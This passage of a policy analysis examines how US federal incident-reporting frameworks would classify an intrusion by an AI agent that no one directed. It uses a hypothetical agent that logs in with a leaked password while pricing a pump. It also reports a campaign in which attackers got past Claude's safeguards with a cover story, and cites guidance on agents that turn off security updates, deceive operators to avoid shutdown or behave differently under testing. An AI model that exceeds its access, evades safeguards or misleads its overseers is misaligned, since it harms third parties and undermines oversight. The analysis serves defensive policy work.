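In the same act, Congress ended the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which ODNI 2.0 had also marked for cuts. It required the director to appoint an official to oversee the center's remaining work and provided that any mention of the center in law would now mean ODNI. Congress made no such arrangements for CTIIC, probably because CTIIC had never been in a statute. The law therefore requires ODNI to have someone in charge of biosecurity intelligence, but not of intelligence support in cyber incidents.

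The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate Intelligence Committee sent to the full Senate on 20 May 2026, would change this arrangement slightly. It would abolish several ODNI bodies and positions, and CTIIC isn't among them. It would give Mission Integration an assistant director whose post exists by law, so at least one inheritor of CTIIC's work would have a clear leader. It would also let the NSA's director "correlate and evaluate intelligence related to national security" and send the results to officials across the government. That could make the NSA a rival center for pooling intelligence, although its main work would still be foreign signals intelligence.

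### Threats with no foreign actor

CTIIC's mandate was wider than its reputation suggests. The founding memorandum covered intelligence about foreign cyber threats and also intelligence "related to cyber incidents affecting U.S. national interests", without requiring foreign involvement. ODNI's plan was more explicit. Under it, Cyber Event Reports would depend on an event's severity or potential impact "regardless of whether it is deemed to be a foreign cyber threat".

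CTIIC could therefore have reported on a break-in by an American company's AI agent if the harm was serious enough. Copying drawings of pumping stations probably would not have been serious enough, but stopping the pumps while trying to measure them probably would have been.

Most of the center's other work concerned foreign threats. It produced a daily summary of them and joint plans to counter them, and its strategic analysts were supposed to study foreign actors' intentions and decisions. Those analysts would have had little to say about a program whose goal was to finish a cost estimate. CTIIC gets a partial yes on the question about mandates. The other two answers are no, because its founding papers don't name an AI as a source of incidents or explain how to handle one.

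ODNI's fact sheet mentions only that the NIC monitors "intelligence related to cyber threats". It is not publicly known whether reports on domestic incidents were among the "core functions" that moved to CTIIC's successors.

The Senate bill would narrow another possible route by confining the intelligence office at the Department of Homeland Security to foreign threats and forbidding it to collect information targeting Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. There are good civil-liberties reasons to keep intelligence agencies away from American firms, but in the Texas case the office couldn't gather information about the firm whose agent broke in.

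### When the evidence is in different places

Suppose the Texas firm insists that its agent acted alone. The FBI has server records showing the login and the copied files. The model's developer has a log of every page the agent opened, including an obscure one about pumps that it visited just before it looked for the password. The NSA has an intercepted message in which a foreign officer mentions hiding text on an engineering website.

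These pieces of information mean little separately, but together they suggest that an outsider planted instructions for the agent. The AI would then be a tool, and the FBI would have someone to look for. If nobody combines the pieces, the FBI may well conclude that no one instructed the agent.

CTIIC could have compared the NSA's message with the FBI's records, but it had no investigative powers, so it couldn't have demanded the developer's log. The Senate bill would also state that the Director of National Intelligence has no subpoena power. The FBI would have had to get the log, by consent or through a court, and then share it with CTIIC. Getting the log is no harder since CTIIC closed, but comparing it with the intelligence agencies' holdings is harder because no office is now known to do that work.

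Losing CTIIC would matter less if the AI agent really had acted alone, because the intelligence agencies could then contribute only the fact that none of them had seen any sign of someone directing it. Even that fact is more useful from a body that pools the agencies' intelligence, since the NSA can vouch only for its own files. The loss is more dangerous if a foreign intelligence service blames its own attack on a runaway agent, because the only evidence against its story may be in a file that the investigators don't know exists.

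For a significant incident, a Cyber UCG can still combine information from its members. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) directs these groups to share information and intelligence quickly among their members while protecting intelligence sources and companies' sensitive information. The developer could be a member. But a UCG forms only after officials judge an incident significant, whereas CTIIC's staff were supposed to be watching every day. After a smaller break-in, an FBI agent would have to approach the intelligence agencies herself, and she would probably do so only if she already suspected foreign involvement.

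## Severity scales and report forms: where the culprit is recorded

How much help that FBI agent gets depends partly on how severe other officials judge the break-in to be. Federal agencies rate severity on a six-level scale, and CISA uses a formula to score incidents from details that come mostly from the victim's report. A description of the culprit can enter the official record at any of these stages, often months before investigators determine who was responsible.

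### The six levels of the severity schema

The federal cybersecurity centers adopted the Cyber Incident Severity Schema under PPD-41 so that every department would judge incidents the same way. According to the annexes of the 2016 *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, departments use it to decide how urgently to respond, how senior the coordinating officials should be and how much effort to commit.

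| Level | Name and color | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
| 4 | Severe (red) | Significant impact likely on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3 | High (orange) | Demonstrable impact likely on any of these, or on public confidence |
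| 2 | Medium (yellow) | Impact possible |
| 1 | Low (green) | Impact unlikely |
| 0 | Baseline (white) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |

Incidents at Level 3 or above count as significant and may lead to a Cyber UCG. CISA's 2024 draft update would apply the response plan from Level 2, because some Level 2 incidents need a few of the same arrangements. The levels can confuse officials who also handle floods and hurricanes, because the Department of Homeland Security's scale for physical disasters is numbered in the opposite direction, so a Level 5 cyber emergency corresponds to a Level 1 disaster.

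Officials decide on a severity level by discussion. In the draft, CISA calls the schema a qualitative baseline and leaves the decision to the agencies in the Cyber Response Group, or to the National Security Council if those agencies disagree. Besides the impact on the nation, the agencies consider threat intelligence and "geopolitical context". Many of the departments responsible for particular industries have written their own versions of the schema since 2016.

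None of the six definitions mentions an attacker, so an official could rate what the Texas engineering firm's agent did without deciding who or what was to blame. Copied drawings would probably rate Level 1 or 2, and a large city's loss of water Level 3 or higher, whatever the agent had been trying to do.

### Rating what an attacker intends

Two more columns in the schema concern the attacker. The column of observed actions lists the four stages of ODNI's Cyber Threat Framework, with later stages matched to higher severity levels. These stages fit an AI agent fairly well.

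The column of intended consequences is harder to apply to an agent. It runs from physical damage at the top, through wrecking hardware, destroying data and shutting off a key service, down to stealing information, financial crime and nuisance attacks such as defacing a website. CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea* describes the column as assessing the attacker's intent. The obvious entry for the Texas agent is theft of sensitive information, which describes what it did, but its aim was to price a pump.

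The mismatch does little harm once the damage is known, because an official can rate the damage. It matters more when defenders catch an intruder early, for instance one that has entered a dam's control network but changed nothing yet, because the severity then depends on what the intruder would have done next. The presence of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, in American infrastructure was alarming because of what the group planned to do. CISA's draft quotes Jen Easterly, the agency's director in 2024, warning that the group was burrowing in to be ready for destructive attacks in a crisis.

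An official could reasonably rate a stray agent in the same network lower, since it has no such plan, but she would be unwise to rate it much lower. The agent might open a floodgate tomorrow because that appeared to be a step in its task, whereas a foreign service has reasons to wait until a war starts. She may also have better evidence about the agent's purpose than she would about a spy's, if the firm hands over its records.

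Harry and Gallagher (2017), in *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events*, objected to matching actions and intentions to levels for reasons unrelated to AI. The same act can have very different results. Damage to computer hardware ranks high on the schema, but it may cause only a short interruption if the victim has spares, and it will matter little to the government if the victim is a youth soccer league.

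They also used the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures to show how far apart two honest ratings can be. The hack came with threats against theaters that showed the studio's film about North Korea's leader. An official who considered only Sony's finances and reputation could rate it Level 1, while another could choose Level 3 because the threats were an assault on free speech. Had the United States retaliated militarily and North Korea responded, the hack might have met the criteria for Level 4. The higher ratings depend on the threats and on a foreign government, so if an AI agent acting without human direction had done the same damage to Sony's computers, only the case for Level 1 would remain.

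As an alternative, Harry and Gallagher propose a Cyber Disruption Index, which combines the scope of a disruption, its magnitude on the affected devices and its duration. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the culprit, so blocking a billing system for two days would score the same whether an AI agent or a gang did it. The index suits a case with no human attacker better than the schema does, but it covers only disruption, and only the effects on the victim itself. Harry and Gallagher also rely on the attacker's apparent motive to decide whether an incident is disruption or information theft in the first place.

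Harry and Gallagher's data suggest that the schema will rarely matter for stray agents. They collected 2,030 cyber events that English-language sources reported between January 2014 and August 2016. About two thirds involved the theft or misuse of information. Of the 668 disruptive events, 96 percent were defaced websites, hijacked accounts or floods of traffic aimed at public-facing servers. They conclude that victims should be able to handle the vast majority of events themselves, and their collection probably leaves out the most trivial ones because it relies on published reports. If break-ins by stray agents follow a similar pattern, few will reach the Cyber Response Group. For the rest, the lasting federal record will be the victim's report and whatever CISA produces from it.

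### How CISA turns a report into a score

CISA scores incidents with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS). Its name in older documents is the NCCIC Cyber Incident Scoring System, after the Homeland Security operations center that built it. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which took effect in April 2017, set out the system's eight categories.

| Category | What it describes | Possible entries | Who supplies it |
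|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Harm to services | From no impact to loss of a critical service | Victim agency |
| Information impact | Data stolen or damaged | From no impact to destruction of a critical system | Victim agency |
| Recoverability | Time and help needed | Regular, supplemented, extended, not recoverable | Victim agency |
| Location of observed activity | Part of the network reached | Seven levels, from the internet-facing edge to safety systems, or unknown | Victim agency |
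| Observed activity | Stage of the intrusion | The Cyber Threat Framework's stages | CISA, from the attack vector if known |
| Actor characterization | Type of actor | No published list | CISA |
| Cross-sector dependency | How far other industries rely on the victim | A weighting factor from Homeland Security analysts | CISA |
| Potential impact | National effect if the victim lost all service | An estimate | CISA |

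Every possible entry in a category carries a number of points, and every category carries a weight. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the calculation as a weighted average that produces a result between 0 and 100. CISA multiplies the points for each entry by the weight of its category and adds up the results. If the points in every category run from 0 to 100, the formula is:

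Score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

Here *w* is a category's weight and *s* is the points for the entry chosen.

CISA's own weights and points do not appear to be public. The public calculator, US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, uses the same method with made-up settings, and the government's real configuration is different, according to a notice on it. US-CERT was the Homeland Security team that handled incident reports before CISA existed. Organizations that want to use the system are supposed to choose their own values.

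CISA then assigns the score to a priority level. The levels use the severity schema's colors and wording, except that CISA splits the baseline level into blue for minor events and white for negligible ones. The guidelines describe each level by its likely harm and give no cut-off scores. The priority affects how urgently CISA acts, what help it can offer without further approval, and whether it recommends alerting senior officials.

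When a federal agency's incident meets the criteria for High (orange), CISA suggests that the agency designate it a major incident. The agency makes the final decision. If it agrees, it must report the incident to Congress within seven days.

### One intrusion, four culprits

A variation on the Texas case shows how the actor category can affect a score. The engineering firm's agent is again pricing a pump, but this time it finds a contractor's password in a public file and uses it to log in to the Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that runs dams and pumping plants in the western states. It copies a manufacturer's confidential drawings from the bureau's business network, and nothing stops working.

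All the weights and points below are invented, because CISA's are not available. The weights add up to 100.

| Category | Entry | Weight | Points | Weight × points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | No impact to services | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Information impact | Proprietary information breach | 20 | 45 | 900 |
| Recoverability | Regular | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Location | Business network | 15 | 30 | 450 |
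| Observed activity | Effect | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Moderate | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Potential impact | High | 10 | 70 | 700 |
| **Total without the actor** | | **90** | | **3,750** |
| Actor characterization | To be decided | 10 | ? | ? |

The score is 37.5 points (3,750 divided by 100) before the culprit is considered. The actor category then adds a tenth of the points the analyst assigns to it.

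| Actor | Invented points | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | 100 | 47.5 |
| Criminal gang | 60 | 43.5 |
| Unknown | 30 | 40.5 |
| AI agent that nobody directed | 0 | 37.5 |

The bureau lost the same drawings in all four cases, but the scores differ by up to 10 points. If the next priority level began at 45, only the foreign service's break-in would fall in it.

The actor category can change the score by at most its share of the total weight, multiplied by 100. This rule holds for any set of weights, though the example's numbers are not evidence about CISA's system. If CISA gave all eight categories the same weight, the actor could move the score by 12.5 points. If the actor's weight in the example rose from 10 to 20 and the other weights stayed the same, the score would range from 34.1 to 52.3, a difference of about 18 points.

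An analyst might also decide that software is not an "actor" and leave the category out. She would then divide 3,750 by the remaining weight of 90, for a score of 41.7. That is higher than the 37.5 for an agent worth zero points, and higher than the score for an unknown culprit. The same finding, that nobody ordered the intrusion, could therefore produce either 37.5 or 41.7, depending on how the analyst fills in the form. The public calculator treats an unanswered category as zero, and US-CERT warns that the score is inaccurate until the user has answered every category.

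Zero points may be the wrong value for an undirected agent in any case. The argument for a low value is that the drawings are less dangerous with an engineering firm than with a foreign service, and the firm would probably delete them if asked. The argument for a higher one is that a company may run hundreds of copies of the same agent, each likely to do the same thing when it comes across a password, while a spy who succeeds once needs time to try again. A sensible value would depend on how many copies are running and whether the operator has stopped them, and a single label for the type of actor doesn't record either.

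### What CISA publishes about the actor

The guidelines define actor characterization as "the type of actor(s) involved in the incident (if known)". According to CISA, its analysts, rather than the agency reporting the incident, choose the entry. The guidelines don't list the options.

Therefore, nobody outside the government can tell whether one of the options fits an AI. The phrase "type of actor" is broad enough to include one, and CISA could presumably add an "AI agent" entry to an internal list without a new law or regulation, if it hasn't already. But an agency that knows its intruder was an AI has no box for that finding. It would have to explain it elsewhere in the report and hope the analyst noticed.

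The timing also limits what this category can record. A civilian agency has one hour to report after its security staff identify an incident, and CISA then has one hour to send back a tracking number and a risk rating. An analyst may therefore be scoring the actor within two hours of the discovery. Attributing the SolarWinds intrusion took months. The first score for the Bureau of Reclamation would almost certainly treat the actor as unknown, unless the Texas firm had already called to admit responsibility.

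CISA accepted this so that agencies could report sooner. One aim of the 2017 guidelines was to speed up reporting by moving the analysis of causes to the end of the handling process. Agencies must send updates as they learn more, so CISA can correct a first guess about the culprit.

### Attack vectors: is "improper usage" the nearest fit?

When an agency knows how the intruder got in, it should also tell CISA the attack vector, meaning the method of attack. Agencies choose from nine:

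- Unknown
- Attrition, which covers brute-force methods such as guessing passwords or flooding a service with traffic
- Web
- Email or phishing
- External or removable media
- Impersonation or spoofing
- Improper usage
- Loss or theft of equipment
- Other

CISA defines "improper usage" as an incident that results when "an authorized user" violates the organization's acceptable usage policies and no earlier category applies. The name seems to fit an agent that misbehaves, but CISA's examples are both about users: one installs file-sharing software and loses sensitive data, and another does something illegal on a system.

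The Texas agent was never an authorized user of the Bureau of Reclamation's network, so that entry is wrong. "Impersonation" doesn't fit either. The agent logged in as somebody else, but the definition concerns replacing legitimate content or services with a malicious substitute. "Attrition" is ruled out because the agent didn't guess the password. An analyst might choose "web" if the agent used a login page, but that would stretch the definition, which refers to attacks launched *from* a website. The best entry is probably "other", which covers methods that fit nowhere else.

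The vectors describe how an intruder got into a network, so the Texas agent's entry under "other" doesn't record what the agent was. A human thief who used the same leaked password would also fall under "other", because the list has no entry for the use of a valid password by the wrong party. If the agent had guessed the password, the correct entry would be "attrition", as it would be for a person.

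"Unknown" is a poor choice for the Texas case once the facts are known. CISA accepts it on an initial report if the reporting agency has not identified the cause, and lets that agency change it later.

The answer is different if the agent belongs to the victim. Suppose the bureau runs its own AI agent to sort maintenance requests, and the agent uses its legitimate access to search personnel files for an engineer's name. "Improper usage" fits this case better than any other vector, if the bureau counts an agent as a user and its policies cover what agents may do. But that entry still puts the agent in the same group as an employee who downloads pirated films, and if the agent was working through an employee's account, it suggests that the employee broke the rules.

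The choice of vector can also affect the score. CISA determines the "observed activity" category from the vector if the vector is known, so an entry of "other" or "unknown" gives its analysts little information for that category too.

Even so, the current terms fit an AI culprit better than the ones they replaced. Under US-CERT's *Federal Incident Reporting Guidelines*, the category for unauthorized access applied when "an individual" gained access without permission. CISA now uses a 2014 statute's definition of an incident, which covers any occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates security or acceptable use policies. The actions of both the Texas agent and the bureau's own agent would qualify.

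A private company that reports voluntarily gets even less prompting to name a culprit. The annex on reporting in the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* suggests telling the government who was affected, what happened, how and when the victim detected it, what the victim has done since, and whom it has notified. The Ohio utility could follow all of this advice without mentioning that an AI agent had copied its drawings. The plan leaves identifying the culprit to investigators, whose attribution tasks include assessing the capabilities of likely threat actors and interviewing witnesses or perpetrators "if possible". An investigator could question a language model, but its account of why it did something would be weaker evidence than its logs.

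### Threat sources in NIST SP 800-30

Special Publication 800-30, a 2012 guide to assessing risks before an incident, does classify causes. It was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies. The guide divides threat sources into four types, which closely resemble the dangers listed in PPD-41's preamble. It isn't an incident form, but security staff have learned its categories and tend to use them after incidents as well.

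**Adversarial** sources are individuals, groups, organizations or states that try to exploit an organization's dependence on computers. The Texas agent is none of these. The engineering firm is an organization, but it wasn't trying to exploit anything.

**Accidental** sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work. Whoever left the password in a public file clearly made a mistake. The employee in Texas was doing everyday work, but requesting a cost estimate was not obviously an error. The category also leaves out the party that logged in.

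**Structural** sources are failures of equipment, environmental controls or software caused by age, exhausted resources or other conditions outside the expected operating range. An agent that goes beyond its task fits the last of these conditions fairly well. This is the closest category on the list, so the break-in would be classified as a software failure.

**Environmental** sources are natural disasters and failures of outside infrastructure that the organization can't control. Another company's runaway program would also be outside the Bureau of Reclamation's control, but few assessors would classify it as environmental.

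The structural entry has a practical drawback. NIST has assessors rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, but for the other three types of threat source they rate only how far the effects might reach. Unlike a worn-out disk, an agent that finds one login blocked may try another. In a human attacker, an assessor would rate this ability to get around obstacles as capability. Treating the agent as a fault would lead the bureau to prepare for it as it prepares for a crash, with backups and spare parts.

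Treating the agent as an adversary has the opposite drawback. The assessor would have to rate its intent to harm the bureau, which may be nil, and how deliberately it targeted the bureau, which it found by accident. With two of the three ratings low, she might conclude that the threat was low too. The most accurate assessment would rate capability high and intent and targeting low, which NIST's scales allow. NIST also lets organizations adapt its tables, so an agency could add a fifth type for undirected AI agents. Without one, two careful assessors could put the same agent under different headings.

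### CIRCIA, the reporting law without a final rule

Once CISA's final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will replace voluntary reporting for many companies. Operators of critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

CISA is well behind schedule on its cyber incident reporting rule. Congress expected a final rule in the fall of 2025, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert. CISA moved its target to May 2026, and then a funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security disrupted the town halls planned for the spring, according to *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026), from the security company Bright Defense. CISA held the meetings in June. A regulatory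 document published soon afterwards listed September as the new date, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

Companies probably have no duty to report under CIRCIA in December 2026. On 4 September, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* only that the CIRCIA rule "may finally be taking shape", and Bright Defense still described it as unfinished on 21 September. Even if CISA published the rule late in the fall, a major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication.

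The law requires a victim's report to include, where applicable, identifying or contact information for each actor the victim reasonably believes to be responsible. CISA's 2024 proposed rule kept this requirement. Under the proposal, whether an incident was substantial depended on its effects, regardless of its cause, so a serious intrusion by an AI agent acting without human direction would be reportable.

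If the Ohio utility had to complete such a report about the Texas agent's break-in, it would probably name the engineering firm as the adversary. The firm has a name, an address and a telephone number, while an AI agent has no contact details except its operator's. The utility's lawyer could defend the entry, because the utility might well believe the firm was responsible. A reader without the full story would see a Texas company where other reports have a ransomware gang.

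The utility could instead leave the field blank, since the requirement applies only "where applicable". Or it could enter the agent and describe it, since the law doesn't define "actor" as a person. A cautious lawyer could make either choice, and utilities would probably differ. They would have to choose within 72 hours, when most victims know only an internet address. The law requires a supplementary report if substantial new information comes to light, so the utility could correct the entry later.

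CIRCIA requires the victim to report. The engineering firm has the agent's logs and would know before anyone else that no person had ordered the break-in, but CIRCIA would not require it to report what its agent did to somebody else. Some states have started to require certain AI developers to report their models' conduct.

### The same break-in on every list

Which entries apply to an AI agent that no one directed depends on the list and on whether the agent came from outside the victim's network or already worked inside it.

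| Record | An outside company's agent breaks in | The victim's own agent strays |
|---|---|---|
| Severity schema, intended consequence | Theft of sensitive information | Probably none that fits |
| NCISS actor characterization | Unknown, unless CISA has an unpublished entry for AI | The same |
| Federal attack vector | Other | Improper usage |
| NIST SP 800-30 threat source | Structural, as a software failure | Structural, or accidental if an employee gave it too much access |
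| CIRCIA report, for a company | The company that runs the agent, or blank | The victim itself, or blank |

An analyst who later wanted to count incidents caused by an autonomous AI could not do so by selecting an entry on the form. "Other" would also include incidents caused by people using leaked passwords, "improper usage" would include those caused by careless employees, and a search for named companies would include those where a company was a real suspect. The analyst would have to read the written descriptions, and would find only the cases where someone had mentioned the AI.

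Most of these definitions cover an intrusion that no person directed. But none of the published lists includes an AI as the source of an incident, and none of the instructions covers what an official should enter when an AI is the culprit. CISA could change this with little effort. It already chooses the actor entry itself, so it could publish its options and include an AI among them. It could also add a line to the CIRCIA form while the rule is unfinished.

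## AI as target or tool: federal AI playbooks and alerts, 2025-2026

CISA has a separate document for incidents that involve AI, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. It is a guide for companies that build or use AI and are willing to report problems to the government. Apart from the October 2026 guidance on agents that act without instruction, federal documents on AI and intrusions mostly treat the AI as the target or focus on identifying the person using it. Of these, a May 2026 guide to AI agents comes closest to allowing for another possibility.

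### A playbook for attacks on AI

The playbook came out of two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an invented incident. CISA ran them in 2024 with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with technology companies, federal agencies and foreign governments. The scenario for the second was an attack involving AI in the financial sector. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aim was to capture information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents" and find out what companies and officials could usefully share.

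The playbook defines an AI incident, roughly, as an event that unlawfully endangers an AI system, the systems that depend on it or the information they hold. If a thief tricks a bank's chatbot into giving out account details, the bank has had an AI incident. The Texas engineering firm's case does not obviously qualify, because its agent kept working as usual and the computers in danger belonged to a water utility that may not use AI at all.

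The definition fits better when an agent harms the organization it works for. If the Bureau of Reclamation's own agent searches personnel files for an engineer's name, the agent arguably endangers information on a system that depends on it, and the definition doesn't require an attacker.

CISA asks companies to describe what happened, which AI system it involved, how they noticed it and which techniques the attacker used. It asks them to cite the techniques from ATT&CK, a numbered public catalogue of attackers' methods that the nonprofit MITRE maintains. CISA can then share the information with other federal agencies, the companies in the JCDC and foreign partners. Reporting is voluntary, and the sender can limit how widely a report is shared.

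Attribution is a small part of this arrangement. A technique number, like the attack vectors on federal forms, describes the method but doesn't identify the attacker. Reports from several companies might help an analyst notice that one attacker is behind several incidents, but the playbook doesn't make CISA responsible for identifying that attacker. PPD-41 gives that job to the FBI, and a voluntary guide couldn't reassign it.

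### GTG-1002: a company names a foreign state

CISA had planned mainly for AI companies as victims. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that attackers had used its Claude models against other organizations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the group tried to get into about 30 organizations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work independently.

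There were thirty targets, but there may have been far fewer victims. The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work is harder to interpret, because it depends on what Anthropic counted as a unit of work, and an outsider would need the company's records to check it. Even a precise percentage would not show who wanted the break-ins.

The evidence is fairly clear that Claude was a tool in this campaign, despite its share of the work. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defenses. The group was directing the job, since it had to mislead Claude about the job's purpose.

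The cover story also shows why Anthropic was well placed to make the first part of the attribution. The instructions passed through its own service, so it could see which accounts gave them and what they asked for. That is strong evidence about the operator but weaker evidence about the director, because prompts don't normally reveal who pays the person typing them. Anthropic may well have had other grounds for naming a state, such as the choice of targets or a link to known activity. MeriTalk reports the attribution as something Anthropic "believes".

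Security companies have named state-backed groups for years, often before governments did. Unlike most of them, Anthropic had supplied the attackers' tool. A company in that position might prefer to say that a state adversary, rather than an ordinary criminal, got past its safeguards, but Anthropic also volunteered the embarrassing fact that its product had done most of the work in the attack. The public attribution of GTG-1002 began with Anthropic's judgment alone, whereas several agencies backed the first joint statement on SolarWinds.

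### What two senators asked the government

On 2 December 2025 Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates cyber policy. According to MeriTalk, they asked when Anthropic had told his office or any other federal agency about the attack, which agencies had helped investigate it and how those agencies had responded. They also asked whether the group had successfully targeted federal agencies or contractors, and whether Cairncross knew of similar attacks. They requested a reply by 9 January 2026.

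PPD-41 partly answers the question about agencies, since the FBI would lead the investigation if the campaign counted as significant. The senators still had to ask whether anyone had investigated. They also put the question to an office that Congress created several years after Obama signed PPD-41, so the directive doesn't mention it. MeriTalk's account of the letter cites no federal finding about who was behind the campaign, and the senators' facts come from Anthropic.

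Their question about timing matters in practice because the FBI can attribute an intrusion through an AI service only if it learns of the intrusion, and the company that runs the service may be the first to know. If none of the 30 targets had noticed anything, the federal investigation would have started only when Anthropic chose to report the intrusions.

The senators wrote that Claude had executed 80 to 90 percent of the operation "without any human involvement". They still treated the foreign government as the adversary and the AI as its tool, describing the threat later in the letter as "foreign adversaries deploying autonomous AI systems".

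### The FBI and CISA warnings of November 2026

A year later, federal agencies were describing the same division of labor as an everyday problem. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program that connects AI agents to a language model to test computer systems for weaknesses. Intruders had been misusing it since at least August. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the user types an objective in plain language and the agents carry it out with little further input. So a person always sets the objective, even if that person understands almost nothing of what the agents then do.

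The FBI's warnings about ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, use "actors" to mean the tool's users. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* quotes the bureau's warning that the program helps "threat actors with minimal technical expertise", and Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the bureau blamed a variety of "malicious cyber actors".

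The FBI reserved the word "actor" for the people who chose the targets, and mentioned the developer of ARTEX and the AI models the tool uses as background. The developer, who goes by "Autumn-27", released ARTEX in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, saying that the tool was for authorized testing and denying any part in the attacks. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to models from several American and Chinese companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

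According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX relied mostly on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, because of their capability, low cost and lack of observable guardrails. Those qualities would appeal to attackers in any country, so an investigator can infer little about the nationality of the person behind an intrusion from the fact that a Chinese model carried it out.

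Companies and police made the more specific attributions in these cases. Microsoft attributed one of the campaigns to a China-aligned group, according to iAfrica, and the security company CrowdStrike linked another to Chinese espionage. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organizations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. The FBI didn't name any government in its own alert, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*.

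CISA followed on 30 November with a broader alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It covers ARTEX and similar programs, which it describes as using "super intelligence (SI) agents" to automate parts of an attack. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and infrastructure companies. MeriTalk notes that CISA gave no total and did not identify the federal agencies affected. Throughout the alert, the culprits are "cyber threat actors" who use the agents.

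CISA's main message is that these programs let attackers work faster and against more organizations but don't change the techniques they use. Anthropic partly agrees. It matched all 13,873 observations of malicious activity in one of its reports to ATT&CK categories, but it argues that ATT&CK has no numbers for the behavior that distinguishes the most dangerous actors, such as "AI-directed execution with no human intervention". A victim who follows CISA's playbook and cites ATT&CK can therefore describe each step of an intrusion accurately without mentioning that an AI chose the steps. Even if MITRE added a number for this behavior, it would apply to GTG-1002 as well as to an undirected agent.

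CISA's detection advice has a similar limit. CISA tells defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools, which are signs of automation. An undirected agent might produce the same signs, or neither, as in the Ohio case, where the Texas agent logged in once with a valid password. CISA also recommends preserving disk images, files and copies of memory. This evidence can show what an intruder did on the victim's machines, but the instructions that launched the intruder are usually elsewhere.

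With a program like ARTEX, investigators may be able to find those instructions. The FBI drew its conclusions about models from attacker-controlled copies of the program. Outside researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November. A copy seized in an investigation might show who used it and what they typed.

Alerts about software made for breaking into systems sensibly assume a human culprit. The hardest case is when the software is used legitimately. Suppose a hospital hires a security company to test its network, and the company uses ARTEX with the hospital's permission. The agents find a way into the hospital's billing supplier and keep going. A person started the program and wanted an intrusion, but only into the hospital. The supplier would see the signs CISA tells it to look for and would reasonably report a threat actor. An investigator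 would then have to decide whether the tester had set the limits carelessly or the agents had ignored them, and neither alert has a term for the second finding.

This makes little difference to the victim in the first hours. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos, who said that whoever receives an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may have to work out what can be disconnected without cutting off the water supply.

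### The May 2026 guide to AI agents

Six months before the alerts, CISA and the NSA had co-written a guide that does allow for AI agents misbehaving on their own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is for organizations that build, sell or run AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the two American agencies and the national cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

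The six agencies sort the risks into five groups, including "behaviour", which covers goal misalignment, where an agent pursues its objective in a way its developers did not anticipate. Their example is an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates because they require a restart. Nobody attacked the system or wanted it left unprotected. The agencies also warn that agents can misread ambiguous instructions, or go to extremes when nobody has set clear limits. The Texas agent resembles this last kind, since its employer asked for an estimate and apparently set no limits on where it could look for the figures.

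ASD's ACSC and its partners also describe deception, which goes beyond misunderstanding an instruction. They say some AI systems have shown a capacity to give false information or hide their capabilities. An agent might misrepresent what it has done to avoid being shut down, or conceal a security flaw instead of reporting it. Agents may also behave differently during testing. An agent's own account of an incident could therefore mislead investigators even if no person had tampered with it.

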